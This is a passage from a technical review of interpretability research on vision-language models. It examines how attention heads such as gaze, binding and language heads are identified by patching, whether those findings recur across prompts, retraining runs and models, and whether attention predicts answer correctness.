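Yet the model can usually do without this last reading, since it still gave the right letter in 88.2% of cases when the 32 heads were blocked from the image. Gandikota and colleagues looked for other heads at the colon that had taken over and found none. The tokens between the shape word and the colon had already picked up the letter. Blocking the image from those tokens alone left 96.4% of answers intact, while blocking both routes left 2.6%. This redundancy would have misled anyone who judged the heads by ablation. The binding heads are similar, since blocking them and two related heads from the image at the shape word left 84.9% of answers intact.

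Tests with letters cannot show whether the last set of 32 heads returns a meaning or a word, because a letter such as K is the same in any language. The researchers therefore asked the model to name the shape of a coloured marker in English, German, French or Chinese. They then replaced the 32 heads' outputs with those from a source run that used a different picture and a different language. The model named the source's shape in the language of the original request in 82.0% of cases, and it never switched language. Copying the outputs of another 16 heads, the language heads, switched the language in 95.3% of cases and never changed the shape. Neither general damage nor a single mixed function can explain both results.

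### What became of the gaze heads

Gandikota and colleagues also call the 32 reading heads gaze heads. The name comes from an earlier set of 100 heads, which Gandikota and Bau chose by where the heads attend on comic strips. The table compares every set in the new chain with that published list. The second row combines the 16 binding heads with two heads from the query and key searches.

| Set found by patching | Heads | In the published top 100 | Expected by chance |
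|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the region | 32 | 23 | 2.8 |
| Binding, query and key heads | 18 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Relay heads | 16 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Language heads | 16 | 0 | 1.4 |

Most heads on the published list perform one step, reading a region that the model has already selected. The list contains most of the heads for that step but few of the heads for other steps. It has three binding, query and key heads out of 18, which is hardly more than chance, since about one random draw in five would contain at least as many.

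This narrows Gandikota and Bau's earlier claim that the gaze heads are a control surface linking the model's visual attention to its output. Redirecting these heads does control the description, but apparently because it overrides the last step, regardless of the location passed on by earlier steps. In an ordinary run, the heads that match the question to the picture act before most gaze heads, and an attention score measured at the last token of the prompt mostly misses these earlier heads.

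The 32 heads selected by patching beat the published 100 selected by attention, but the published ranking came from comics, so the comparison changes the task as well as the method. The published 100 gave K in only 64.2% of cases when the researchers patched their queries, and the source's letter in only 50.0% when the heads read the source's image values. When Gandikota and colleagues recomputed the gaze score on the letter task, its top 100 heads reached 65.3% and 93.4%. Most of the gap in the second test therefore came from the change of task. A gap of nine points remains in the first test, and patching needed only a third as many heads.

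Gandikota and Bau wrote the first paper and co-wrote the second, and the main experiments in both use Qwen3-VL-8B. Attention and patching are different methods, so an overlap of 23 heads out of 32 is good evidence that they find related things in this model. But the same group chose the tasks, defined the steps and wrote the software, so this is not an independent replication. The group has released its code and data, so another group could check the chain.

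### One job or several

The binding heads also work at a second point. In a longer version of the task, a strip has six panels, several of which contain the shape in question, and the model lists the letters from left to right. To continue the list, it needs a record of its progress, which could be a count of the letters written, a set of finished panels, or a position up to which everything is done.

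Gandikota and colleagues again built pairs of runs in which the answer shows whether the model stores its progress as a count, a set or a position. The source run has written two letters, from panels 2 and 4. The target run has hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6 and has written nothing. The researchers copied the state at the source's last comma into the target's colon. If that state holds a count of two, the target should skip two hearts and answer from panel 3. If it holds the set of panels already used, the target should answer from panel 1. If it holds the position of the last panel used, the target should answer from panel 6, the first heart after panel 4. When the researchers copied layers 13 to 18, 77.8% to 90.8% of answers matched the count, and at layer 20, 98.4% matched the position. At most 1.2% matched the set at the layers where the position form appeared.

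The position comes largely from the binding heads. After the model had written letters from panels 1 and 3, the researchers gave these heads the keys from a picture in which the second letter had moved to panel 4. In 84.2% of cases, the model then skipped the unused panel 4 and continued with the next matching panel. Random heads never had this effect.

One could describe the binding heads as having two jobs, finding the shape named in a question and finding the letter just written, or as having a single job, matching a text token to its place in the picture. The single-job description is better because it is shorter and also covers the questions about colours that these heads handle. But a much broader description, such as "attends to relevant things", would fit nearly any head, and no paired experiment could contradict it. A useful description is the broadest one that still predicts which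 patches should fail.

The sets also overlap, with four of the 32 reading heads appearing in the published lists as binding heads and another four as relay heads. For example, L21 H11 belongs to the binding set at the shape word and to the reading set at the colon in the same prompt. Its label therefore needs to specify the token as well as the layer and head number. It is unclear whether the head does something different at the two tokens, because the experiments on keys and values treated each set as a whole.

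A head can belong to a set without doing the job the set is named for. One of the 16 relay heads, L35 H25, is in the model's last layer, after all the gaze heads, so it cannot be delivering a location for them to use, though it may affect the answer in some other way. Patching the 16 heads together moves the location in 87.5% of cases, which establishes their combined effect, but some of them may be in the set for a different reason.

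What the reading heads return depends on what is in the panel. With three-letter labels, giving these heads the source's image values produced the source's whole word in only 1.4% of cases and its first letter in another 15.8%. With small drawn objects, copying the heads' outputs made the model name the source's object in only 9.8% of cases. In 15.5%, the model named the object at the source's location in its own picture, so the heads were still passing on a location for other heads to use. A new search found 32 heads that carried the object, with 86.1% success, and 14 of them were in the original 32. "Reads a single letter or a simple shape" describes the original set more accurately than "reads the region".

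Gandikota and colleagues found no small set of heads that selects the next panel when several match, a step that happens in layers 20 to 25. They searched for such heads three times. The best group under their main method had 64 heads and moved the selection in 61.9% of held-out cases. Heads found by the two other methods mattered even less, since setting up to 64 of them to zero left the next letter unchanged in 87% to 99% of cases. The researchers conclude that many heads contribute to the selection.

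### The head as the wrong unit

The head is a unit of the architecture, but it may be the wrong unit to interpret, because nothing in training requires each head to learn one intelligible function. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) develop this objection for text models in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, through a hypothesis called attention superposition. On this hypothesis, a layer performs many elementary operations, each of which moves one kind of information between tokens. A single head takes part in several of these operations, and an operation may need several heads.

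A small example shows how this can defeat the methods described so far. Let a head's output have two numbers, the first for location and the second for colour:

| | Location | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum passed on by the layer | 2 | 0 |

A probe would find colour in both heads, although the layer as a whole passes on none. Ablating head 1 would leave (1, −1), which introduces a colour signal that the ordinary run lacks. If the model's answer about colour then changed, a researcher who treated one head as a complete unit might wrongly conclude that head 1 handles colour.

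Several kinds of evidence suggest that a head in a real model can have more than one job. Successor heads in text models turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but they also help with copying, forming acronyms and comparing numbers. The CogVision probes score each head separately for eight functions, so one head can rank highly for several. He et al. cite a survey of every head in GPT-2, an early text model from OpenAI, that left more than 90% of them uninterpreted. Such failures fit superposition, but they would also occur if the heads did simple things that the researchers hadn't thought of. Jermyn et al. built an artificial case in which five known operations shared two heads, which shows that superposition is possible but not how common it is.

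To find the elementary operations, He and colleagues trained a replacement for each attention layer, called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It receives the same input as the original layer and learns to reproduce its output. Where an ordinary head passes on a whole vector from each token, a Lorsa unit h passes on a single number v and always writes in one fixed direction w:

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h\, v_j^h, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w^h$$

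Here a is an attention weight as before, and z measures how active the unit is at token i. "Low-rank" refers to the restriction to one direction, and the attention is sparse because only the K most active units contribute at any token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a text model from Meta, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads of each layer, with 128 active at a time. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of each layer, with 64 active at a time.

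Many of the units resemble known heads but do narrower jobs. One performs induction, the copying of earlier text, only for the word "you". Two heads of Pythia-160M share this unit's function almost equally. In Llama, six units carry the two numbers to the end of the prompt "36+62=", three for each number. For the first number, one unit responds to values from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. A researcher looking for a head that finds the first number would miss this division.

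About 25% of the units that He and colleagues learned are spread over several original heads, so a single head is sometimes too small to contain a whole operation. For most units, the greater difficulty is that the head also contains many others. The 25% figure describes the trained replacements, and the layers might divide differently with a different number of units or a different limit on how many can be active. The result also comes from text models and may not hold for heads that process images.

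Lorsa units also have problems. Groups of 64 units in Pythia and 128 in Llama share the same queries and keys, because performance fell with smaller groups. Units in a group attend to the same tokens and differ only in what they take from them, so it is doubtful that one can understand them separately. Most units are hardly ever active, and the replacement leaves part of the original output unexplained. It also treats one layer at a time, so it cannot find an operation that several layers share. In an automated test of how easily one can describe the units, they did about as well as the features of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into a few directions from a large learned list. This supports the claim that the units are intelligible, but the test did not compare them with ordinary heads.

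Directions in the residual stream are another alternative to lists of heads. In the list task, the record of progress occupies five dimensions of the state at the comma. Gandikota and colleagues computed an average direction for each panel. They added this direction and the average difference between a comma and a colon to the colon token of a run that had written nothing. The model then started its list after the chosen panel in 96.1% to 97.7% of pictures. With random directions in place of the panel directions, the rate was 8.8% to 63.3%, depending on the panel. Here a direction describes the stored information better than any list of heads, although it doesn't show which components put it there.

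### What interventions on head sets can settle

A defender of head-level work can reply that sets of heads still support precise interventions. Intervening on 16 binding heads moves a location, intervening on 16 language heads changes the language but not the shape, and redirecting 100 gaze heads determines which panel the model describes. In the list task, patching 64 heads made the model continue a finished list in every case and stop an unfinished one in 96.8% of cases. Patching 64 random heads almost never did either.

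The reply holds for these interventions, because none of them requires each head to be a natural unit. In the two-head example, copying the outputs of both heads together would move the location without adding a spurious colour. If an operation is divided among 16 heads, patching all 16 can capture the whole operation. Superposition is therefore a much bigger problem for claims about single heads than for claims about sets of heads, and the strongest results in the planning study are about sets.

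But the intervention copies everything the 16 heads output, including anything that serves other functions. The letter task reveals this extra output only if it changes the letter. Patching a set of heads can therefore have a precise effect on the measured answer while also disturbing answers to other questions. Testing the patched model on unrelated questions would show how much else the intervention transfers along with the location.

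The search ranks heads by their effect when patched alone, so a head that matters only in combination with others may rank too low to be included. The size of the set depends on the 80% rule. A threshold of 70% or 90% would select a different set, and the cutoff between the sixteenth and seventeenth heads may not correspond to any division in the model itself.

A more direct test would be to apply a decomposition like Lorsa to the layers of Qwen3-VL-8B that contain the binding heads. If a few units spread over those heads carry the location, copying just those units should produce K about as often as copying all 16 outputs does, with less effect on everything else. If moving the location requires copying nearly the whole output of the 16 heads, the set would look like a reasonable unit.

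## Checking whether the finding recurs across prompts, training runs and models

The 16 binding heads and the 100 gaze heads belong to one trained copy of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. A general claim such as "VLMs have gaze heads" needs evidence from other trained models. A finding can recur in four ways, each of which needs its own evidence.

| What changes | What recurs | A positive result would be |
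|---|---|---|
| The prompt or the image | The same heads do the same job | Heads chosen on comics also steer descriptions of photographs |
| The task | The same heads contribute to a related task | A head that matters for "in front of" also matters for "at the back of" |
| The training run | A retrained copy has a head that behaves alike | Two copies with different random starting values both contain an induction head |
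| The model | The same search finds a comparable set, and the same intervention works on it | Redirecting gaze heads also steers a model from another developer |

### Why head numbers do not carry over

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping heads 3 and 24, along with all their matrices, would not change the model's answers. Which of a layer's heads takes on a function therefore depends on the random values at the start of training. L14 H24 is a localization head in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the head with that number in another model may do something different. Some models have no such head. Qwen3-VL-2B has 28 layers of only 16 heads, while Qwen3-VL-32B has 64 layers of 64. Fine-tuning is an exception because it starts from heads that already have a function, so it makes sense to check what L14 H24 does afterwards.

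To compare models, researchers apply the same procedure to each and check whether some heads stand out under the same score, what share of the model they make up, how deep they are, and whether the same intervention has the same effect. Depth has to be measured relative to the number of layers, which differs between models. Gandikota and Bau found the ten strongest gaze heads in the second half of each network they compared: layers 16 to 23 of 32 in Ovis1.5-8B, 19 to 24 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-7B, and 24 to 34 of 36 in InternVL3.5-8B.

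### Other prompts and related tasks

Recurrence across prompts is the easiest kind to test because a head number refers to the same head in every prompt. Gandikota and Bau redirected the same 100 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B while asking for the content of a comic strip in five wordings. The success rate ranged from 64.7% to 83.1%, compared with about 7% to 16% for the random-head control. Their main result of 83.1% comes from the wording that worked best, but the effect was large for all five.

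This shows that a set of heads chosen once keeps working, which is a weaker result than selecting the same set again. When Kadir and Sonntag repeated the selection with a different type of question, only 55 of the top 100 heads stayed the same. Both results can be true because many different sets of heads can steer this model to some degree.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on related tasks. It compares language models with the VLMs built from them to find directions in the residual stream, called features, that changed during multimodal training. In LLaVA-MORE, a VLM based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, one feature in layer 7 responds to the relation "above". Removing it lowered accuracy on related yes-or-no questions by 15.5 points and accuracy on general visual questions by only 0.1 points.

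To find the heads that drive a feature, they used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. It needs a clean run, with the original image, and a corrupted run, in which an average image token replaces every image token. The score of a head is

$$s = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \left|\,(z_t^{\text{corrupted}} - z_t^{\text{clean}}) \cdot g_t\,\right|$$

where T is the set of text tokens after the image, z<sub>t</sub> is the head's output at token t before the matrix W<sup>O</sup>, and g<sub>t</sub> is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the feature's strength changes with that output. If the output changes by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.1), the estimated effect is 0.9. One can take the gradient from either run, and Batra and colleagues did both.

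| Relation | Layer of the feature | Top heads, clean gradient | Top heads, corrupted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of | 15 | L13 H1, L12 H12, L13 H18 | L13 H18, L5 H17, L13 H1 |
| At the back of | 20 | L12 H12, L13 H18, L13 H1 | L13 H1, L13 H18, L14 H31 |
| Above | 7 | L5 H17, L6 H5, L0 H31 | L5 H17, L2 H5, L2 H6 |

L13 H1 and L13 H18 both recur for "in front of" and "at the back of". In attention maps for questions about "on top of", L13 H1 also attends to the relevant objects, while the lowest-ranked heads don't. Neither L13 H1 nor L13 H18 appears in the row for "above", but that row is not evidence against them because it concerns a feature in layer 7, which a head in layer 13 cannot influence.

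Calling L13 H1 a head for spatial relations would be premature. The score estimates the head's effect on the feature, and Batra and colleagues did not ablate the head to see whether the answers change. The score uses an absolute value, so a head that suppresses the feature ranks as high as one that strengthens it. The corrupted run also removes the whole image, so any head that carries a lot of visual information to the text could rank highly for every feature a few layers later. Scoring the same heads for non-spatial features at similar depth, such as those for reading text, would show whether this happened.

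Jiang and colleagues report more sharing between tasks. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of their cognitive heads serve more than one of the eight CogVision functions. Whether this is more than chance depends on how many heads each function has. If each has the top 10% of heads, then with eight random sets of that size, about 33% of the selected heads would fall in more than one set, so 18% would be less sharing than expected by chance.

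### Retraining the same architecture

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same kinds of heads appear when a small text model is trained again with different random starting values. They used 26 architectures with 2 to 12 layers and about 7 to 124 million parameters. They did 50 training runs for each architecture with up to 8 layers and 5 for each with 12.

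To compare a head in one copy with its counterpart in another, one must first find the counterpart. Bali and colleagues looked for it in the same layer, by comparing attention patterns on 100 fixed prompts. Let A<sub>h</sub><sup>m</sup>(p) be the full table of attention weights of head h in copy m on prompt p, written out as one long vector. The stability of the head is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \ne m}\; \max_{j}\; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\!\big(A_h^m(p),\, A_j^n(p)\big)$$

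where N is the number of copies, P the set of prompts and j runs over the heads of the same layer in copy n. Suppose a head has average similarities of 0.55, 0.91 and 0.62 with the three heads of that layer in a second copy, and at best 0.69 with those in a third. Its stability is the average of 0.91 and 0.69, or 0.80.

In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. Stability also dipped in the middle of the other deep architectures. In those with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network, and the dip was larger in deeper models. Matching a head with one in any layer raised the scores only slightly. The gaze heads of Qwen3-VL-8B are mostly in layers 20 to 28 of 36, within the same range of relative depth, but that model has 8 billion parameters and is much larger than the ones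 in which the dip was measured.

A stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recur, and it is hard to know what score to expect from unrelated heads. Attention weights are never negative, and many heads put most of their weight on the same sink. If two heads each put 0.8 on the first token and the remaining 0.2 on a different word, their patterns have a similarity of 0.94, even though they share only the sink. Taking the best match raises the score further, and several heads in one copy may have the same match in another. The score also measures only where heads attend. Two heads with the same pattern could pass on different information, and an operation that one head performs in the first copy could be spread over three heads in the second.

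Stability also fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of relations between tokens. Part of the drop must come from prompt length itself, because the first token can attend only to itself. Its row in the attention table is therefore identical for all heads, and that row is one of five for the shortest prompts but only one of fifty for the longest.

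Bali and colleagues trained every architecture with Adam, a standard optimiser, and again with AdamW, which adds weight decay by shrinking all weights slightly at each step. Weight decay clearly increased stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without feed-forward networks, while hardly changing the quality of their predictions. It made little difference to stability in the shallow models with feed-forward networks. Two models could therefore predict about equally well but have heads that recur to very different degrees.

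The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. This fits the view that retrained models arrive at similar information but divide the work differently among their heads. However, Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for the residual stream, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those for the heads. They also ablated heads one at a time and found that, in later layers, the heads that mattered more to the model's predictions tended to be less likely to reappear after retraining. The correlations were small and noisy, so the tendency may not be real.

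The VLM studies contain no equivalent test. Jiang and colleagues varied the random seed only for their probes. Batra and colleagues varied the seed of their feature-extraction method. Gandikota and Bau compared finished models from different developers. An equivalent test would require training one VLM several times, preferably starting from separately trained language models, because copies that start from the same language model inherit its heads and will look more alike than independent runs.

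### Gaze heads in ten models

Gandikota and Bau repeated their search and redirection experiment on ten VLMs. For each model, the table gives the number of redirected heads that worked best, the success rate with that number, and the rate with the same number of random heads from the same range of layers. Chance is 16.7%. The encoder column follows Gandikota and Bau's description of how each model's developers trained it.

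| Model | Vision encoder | Heads redirected | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | trained | 10 | 68.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | trained | 75 | 72.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | trained | 100 | 83.1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | trained | 500 | 70.2 | 12.0 |
| Ovis1.5-8B | trained | 100 | 68.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | trained | 90 | 66.2 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | trained | 140 | 62.7 | 31.0 |
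| LLaVA-1.5-13B | frozen | 160 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | frozen | 100 | 35.3 | 26.7 |
| Bunny-3B | frozen | 10 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

Redirection clearly works in seven of the ten models, all from the Qwen, Ovis and InternVL families. The share of heads that must be redirected ranges from about 2% in Qwen3-VL-2B to about 12% in Qwen3-VL-32B. If Gandikota and Bau had redirected 100 heads in every model, the 32B model would have scored 32.5% and seemed to hardly have the mechanism. Letting the number vary is therefore reasonable, but they chose the best number using the same strips on which they report results, which makes every peak a little too high.

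The control results need as much attention as the peak scores. In Qwen2-VL-7B, random heads scored zero because redirecting them turned nearly every answer into nonsense. The 66.2% score for gaze heads shows that redirecting them disrupts this model's output much less. A gentler intervention would help to show how well other heads could steer the model when its output stays intact.

InternVL3.5-8B poses the opposite problem. Random heads reached 31.0%, nearly twice the chance level, so heads that don't track the panels particularly well can still steer this model. With small sets, they even did better than gaze heads:

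| Heads redirected in InternVL3.5-8B | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| 25 | 14.0 | 29.7 |
| 50 | 36.0 | 40.7 |
| 100 | 46.0 | 33.3 |
| 150 | 57.7 | 32.3 |

All the figures in this series are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests 300 trials rather than the 3,000 the paper reports. With 300 trials, the differences at 10 and 50 heads could easily be chance, but the difference at 25 heads is too large for that. The heads that track the panels best in InternVL3.5 are therefore not the best ones to redirect, whereas in Qwen3-VL-2B the top five alone reached 65.0%, against 13.0% for random heads. The claim that the mechanism "transfers" to InternVL3.5 holds for the large set of heads but not for the top-ranked ones.

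The result of a second experiment also varies across models. Adding the "read in reverse" direction to the residual stream at the best layer flipped the answer in 98.3% of cases in Qwen3-VL-4B, 97.0% in the 8B model and 85% in the 32B model, but only 10% in the 2B model. Redirecting ten heads works well in the 2B model, even though it would appear to lack the mechanism if judged by this test alone.

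A negative result can also come from the test itself. Several of these models crop images to a square. With a wide comic strip, this removed about five of the six panels, and LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 17.8% with 100 heads, almost exactly chance. When Gandikota and Bau squeezed the whole strip into the square instead, the score rose to 24.7%, and using 160 heads raised it to 39.0%.

### Does the vision encoder decide?

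In the table, all the models above 60% have a vision encoder that was trained along with the language model, and the three that do badly have an encoder that stayed frozen. Gandikota and Bau suggest that a head can select a panel only if the image tokens differ clearly from panel to panel. A frozen encoder learned only to match whole images with captions, so its tokens may be too diffuse for such heads to develop. Their data fit this hypothesis, but they don't claim to have confirmed it.

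The best evidence comes from comparing Ovis1.5-8B with Bunny-3B, which both use a SigLIP-so400m encoder. Ovis's developers fine-tuned the encoder, while Bunny's left it frozen. The gaze heads reach 68.7% in Ovis and 8.3% in Bunny. Bunny's smaller size is unlikely to explain the gap, since InternVL3.5-2B is smaller still and reaches 64.0%. This type of encoder is not unsuitable in general either, since it works in Ovis.

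But the two models differ in many other ways, including their training data. Bunny uses a different language model, Phi-2, and passes the encoder's features through a simple two-layer projector, while Ovis learns a special vocabulary for images. Bunny's score of 8% is also odd, because a model that ignored the redirection and described panels at random would score about 17%. Gandikota and Bau report that stronger interventions made Bunny refuse to answer, so the experiment may mostly have measured how easily interventions disrupt Bunny. Before interpreting the result, one would want to know how well Bunny describes a named panel without any intervention.

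The pattern across the other models is weaker evidence than it looks. Outside the Qwen3-VL family, three models have trained encoders and three have frozen ones. If training the encoder made no difference, the trained three would still take the top three places by chance one time in twenty, and Gandikota and Bau noticed the pattern only after seeing the results. Two of the frozen models are LLaVAs, so they hardly count as separate cases. The frozen models also tend to use lower image resolution and different language models, and either difference could be the cause. With so few models, one wrong label in the encoder column would break the pattern.

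The size of the gap also depends on how one treats the control. InternVL3.5-8B beats its control by 31.7 points and LLaVA-1.5-13B beats its own by 25.2, a fairly small difference. With 200 heads, the margins are 22.0 and 22.7 points, so LLaVA-1.5-13B does about as well despite its frozen encoder. LLaVA-NeXT is the clearer failure of the two LLaVAs, with a margin of only 8.6 points. Settling the question would require training the same VLM twice, once with the encoder frozen and once with it trainable, with everything else unchanged.

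### Readable attention without control

Localization heads make the simple form of the hypothesis harder to accept. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which also has a frozen encoder according to Gandikota and Bau, Kang and colleagues could use the attention maps of three heads to find the object that a phrase names. The model's image tokens must therefore differ enough from place to place for a few heads to pick out the right location. Yet redirecting its 150 best gaze heads steered the description in only 38.7% of trials, compared with 16.3% for random heads.

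So a model can have heads whose attention clearly shows where an object is, even though forcing a set of heads to attend elsewhere has little effect on its answer. LLaVA may rely on other routes. Its text tokens may already have collected the necessary information in earlier layers, as the tokens between the shape word and the colon did in the panel experiment. Or the results may differ because the two experiments used different heads and very different pictures, with ordinary photographs in one and six comic panels squeezed to a sixth of the image width in the other. Redirecting LLaVA's own localization heads on photographs would separate these explanations. Until someone does, there is no reason to expect heads with good attention maps to control the answer, or to doubt the maps because redirecting heads has little effect.

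### CogVision's claim of universality

Jiang and colleagues make the broadest claim of recurrence. They probed six models from three families and call their cognitive heads universal, because only a few heads score highly in each model and the maps of head scores correlate fairly strongly between models.

The correlation is difficult to interpret because Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they paired each head in one model with a head in another, even though the models have different numbers of layers and heads. The pairing method can greatly change the correlation. For example, if two models had four heads each, with scores of (0.95, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.95), the correlation would be −0.33 if the heads were paired by position, but 1 if each model's scores were sorted from high to low before pairing. Sorting would make any two models with a few high scores and many low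 ones look alike.

Stretching the maps to the same size would preserve depth, but the order of heads within a layer would still be arbitrary. A high correlation would then mainly show that the same functions are easiest to decode at similar depths, not that the models have matching heads. The probes make a correlation based on depth more likely, because each one also receives the average output of its layer, which gives all the heads in that layer similar scores.

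Other results from the same study look less consistent across models. Heads in the Qwen and InternVL models attend more to text, while those in Gemma attend more to the image, and larger models have more high-scoring heads than smaller ones. Masking the mathematics heads also had very different effects from one model to the next. In all six models, a probe can easily decode each function from only a few heads, but the masking results suggest that those heads often have different roles in different models.

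### Fine-tuning, quantisation and other kinds of input

People who use an open-weight model often fine-tune it or quantise it (store its weights with fewer bits to save memory). Batra and colleagues offer some evidence on fine-tuning, although they studied features rather than heads. They removed the same ten spatial features from PaliGemma 2, a VLM from Google, before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Removal lowered accuracy by an average of 3.2 points before tuning and 12.3 points after. The loss grew from 2 points to 31 for "right side of" but stayed at 10 for "ahead of". For two features, removal slightly raised accuracy before tuning but lowered it afterwards.

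Some of that growth is expected, since Batra and colleagues picked the features for their large effect in the tuned model. But the direction in the residual stream was the same before and after tuning, and its importance still grew severalfold. A head's importance could also change while its index and even its attention pattern stay the same. A list of heads from a published model is therefore only a starting point for interpreting a fine-tuned version.

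None of the three VLM studies in this comparison repeats its head search on a quantised copy of the model, though this would take little compute. A researcher could select the top 100 heads again and count how many match the original set. Kadir and Sonntag found that two random halves of the same data share 96 to 99 heads, so a much smaller overlap would point to a real change. The researcher would then repeat the intervention, because the same heads can be selected but lose their effect.

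There is little evidence beyond still images. In Qwen3-VL-4B, about 30 of the CoRe heads that Sun and colleagues found recur across photographs, videos and documents, as measured by an attention score. The gaze, CogVision and model-diffing experiments use only still images. The gaze test would be easy to adapt to speech. A researcher could play the model a recording of six people talking in turn, ask what the third one said, and check which heads shift their attention to that part of the recording.

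## Checking whether a head's attention explains the answer or predicts its correctness

A set of heads can recur across prompts and models and still be of little use for understanding any particular answer. For example, researchers showed PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter VLM from Google, a photograph of a dog and asked whether the dog was wearing a collar. The model's attention was tightly concentrated on the dog, but it wrongly answered no.

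Suppose a model attends to the dog in a photograph when asked whether the dog is wearing a collar. Hiding the dog would test whether the answer depends on that region, but not whether the answer is correct. An answer can depend entirely on the dog and still be wrong if later layers process the heads' output incorrectly. It can also be right without depending on the picture, because a model that has learned that most dogs in photographs wear collars will often be right by saying yes. Evidence about one therefore doesn't settle the other, and the two need different experiments.

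### Attention and correct answers

The collar example comes from *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (2026), in which Mann, Saravanan and colleagues tested whether sharply focused attention is a sign of a correct answer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, they averaged attention over all heads and all answer tokens to get one map of the image. They measured each map's sharpness in two ways. One is the map's entropy, which is low when a few patches hold most of the attention. (This differs from the spatial entropy that Kang and colleagues used.) The other is the number of separate bright areas beyond the first.

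Across 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of extra bright areas (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same project, with the same questions and correlations, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

To compare warning signs, they used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A useless score gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one gives 1. The AUROC is convenient for comparisons because it needs no threshold,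 but without a threshold it doesn't show how many false alarms to expect in use.

The next table gives the AUROCs on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
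| Probe on the hidden state, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The hidden state is the residual stream after a given layer. Attention sharpness is useless for predicting wrong answers on POPE. POPE contains only one type of question, so this result can't be due to mixing tasks in which sharpness has opposite effects.

Attention maps contain some information about correctness. Mann and colleagues trained a neural network on the maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 to predict which answers were correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.956 for the best hidden-state probe. They conclude that attention carries a weak and complicated signal. That is plausible, but the comparison puts attention at a disadvantage because the maps supply 18,432 numbers per question and the hidden state only 4,096. If the attention network had the same share of the 1,000 POPE questions for training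 as the other probes, it trained on about 600 examples.

The hidden state also contains the answer the model is about to give. If most of LLaVA's mistakes are false yeses, a probe can do fairly well by scoring every yes as less likely to be correct. A baseline given only the answer would show how much of the 0.956 comes from this. The hidden state's advantage also depends on the probe, because a linear probe on the last layer reached only 0.620, less than the attention network. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* also reports the same three hidden-state AUROCs for POPE and LLaVA-Bench, a set of 90 open-ended questions, which looks like an error in the table.

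Neither measure of sharpness accounts for where the attention falls, which is a more basic limitation. A map tightly focused on the sofa scores as high as one focused on the dog. For some questions, sharp attention isn't desirable. In another example, LLaVA had to count the baseball players in a picture of three. Its attention formed three separate areas, as it should, but the model answered "four" with a confidence of 0.92. The study refutes the idea that sharp attention indicates a trustworthy answer, but it did not test whether attention to the right object indicates one.

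*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It reports that the deep layers of VLMs focus on a few patches containing the relevant evidence, often even when the answer is wrong. Highlighting those patches while the model ran improved its accuracy, so their location was useful information that the model had not used. Attention to the evidence could still help predict correctness if it were less common when the answer is wrong. For example, if attention landed on the evidence in 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, a simple hit-or-miss score would have an AUROC of 0.65. The actual value can't be calculated from the word "often".

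*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), which tests whether a VLM's written reasoning is faithful, distinguishes two kinds of failure. In the first, the model hardly attends to the relevant region and contradicts itself, as if it were guessing. In the second, the model attends to the right region but describes the wrong attribute. An attention score could help detect the first kind, but it would make the second kind look trustworthy.

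*SPD-Faith Bench* interprets the misdescriptions as rationalisation, in which the model makes up a plausible story that overrides the evidence it attends to. A simpler possibility is that the heads attended to the right region but did not pass on the right attribute. To tell the two apart, one could decode the attribute from the heads' outputs, or patch in outputs from a run in which the model described the region correctly.

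### Deleting the attended region

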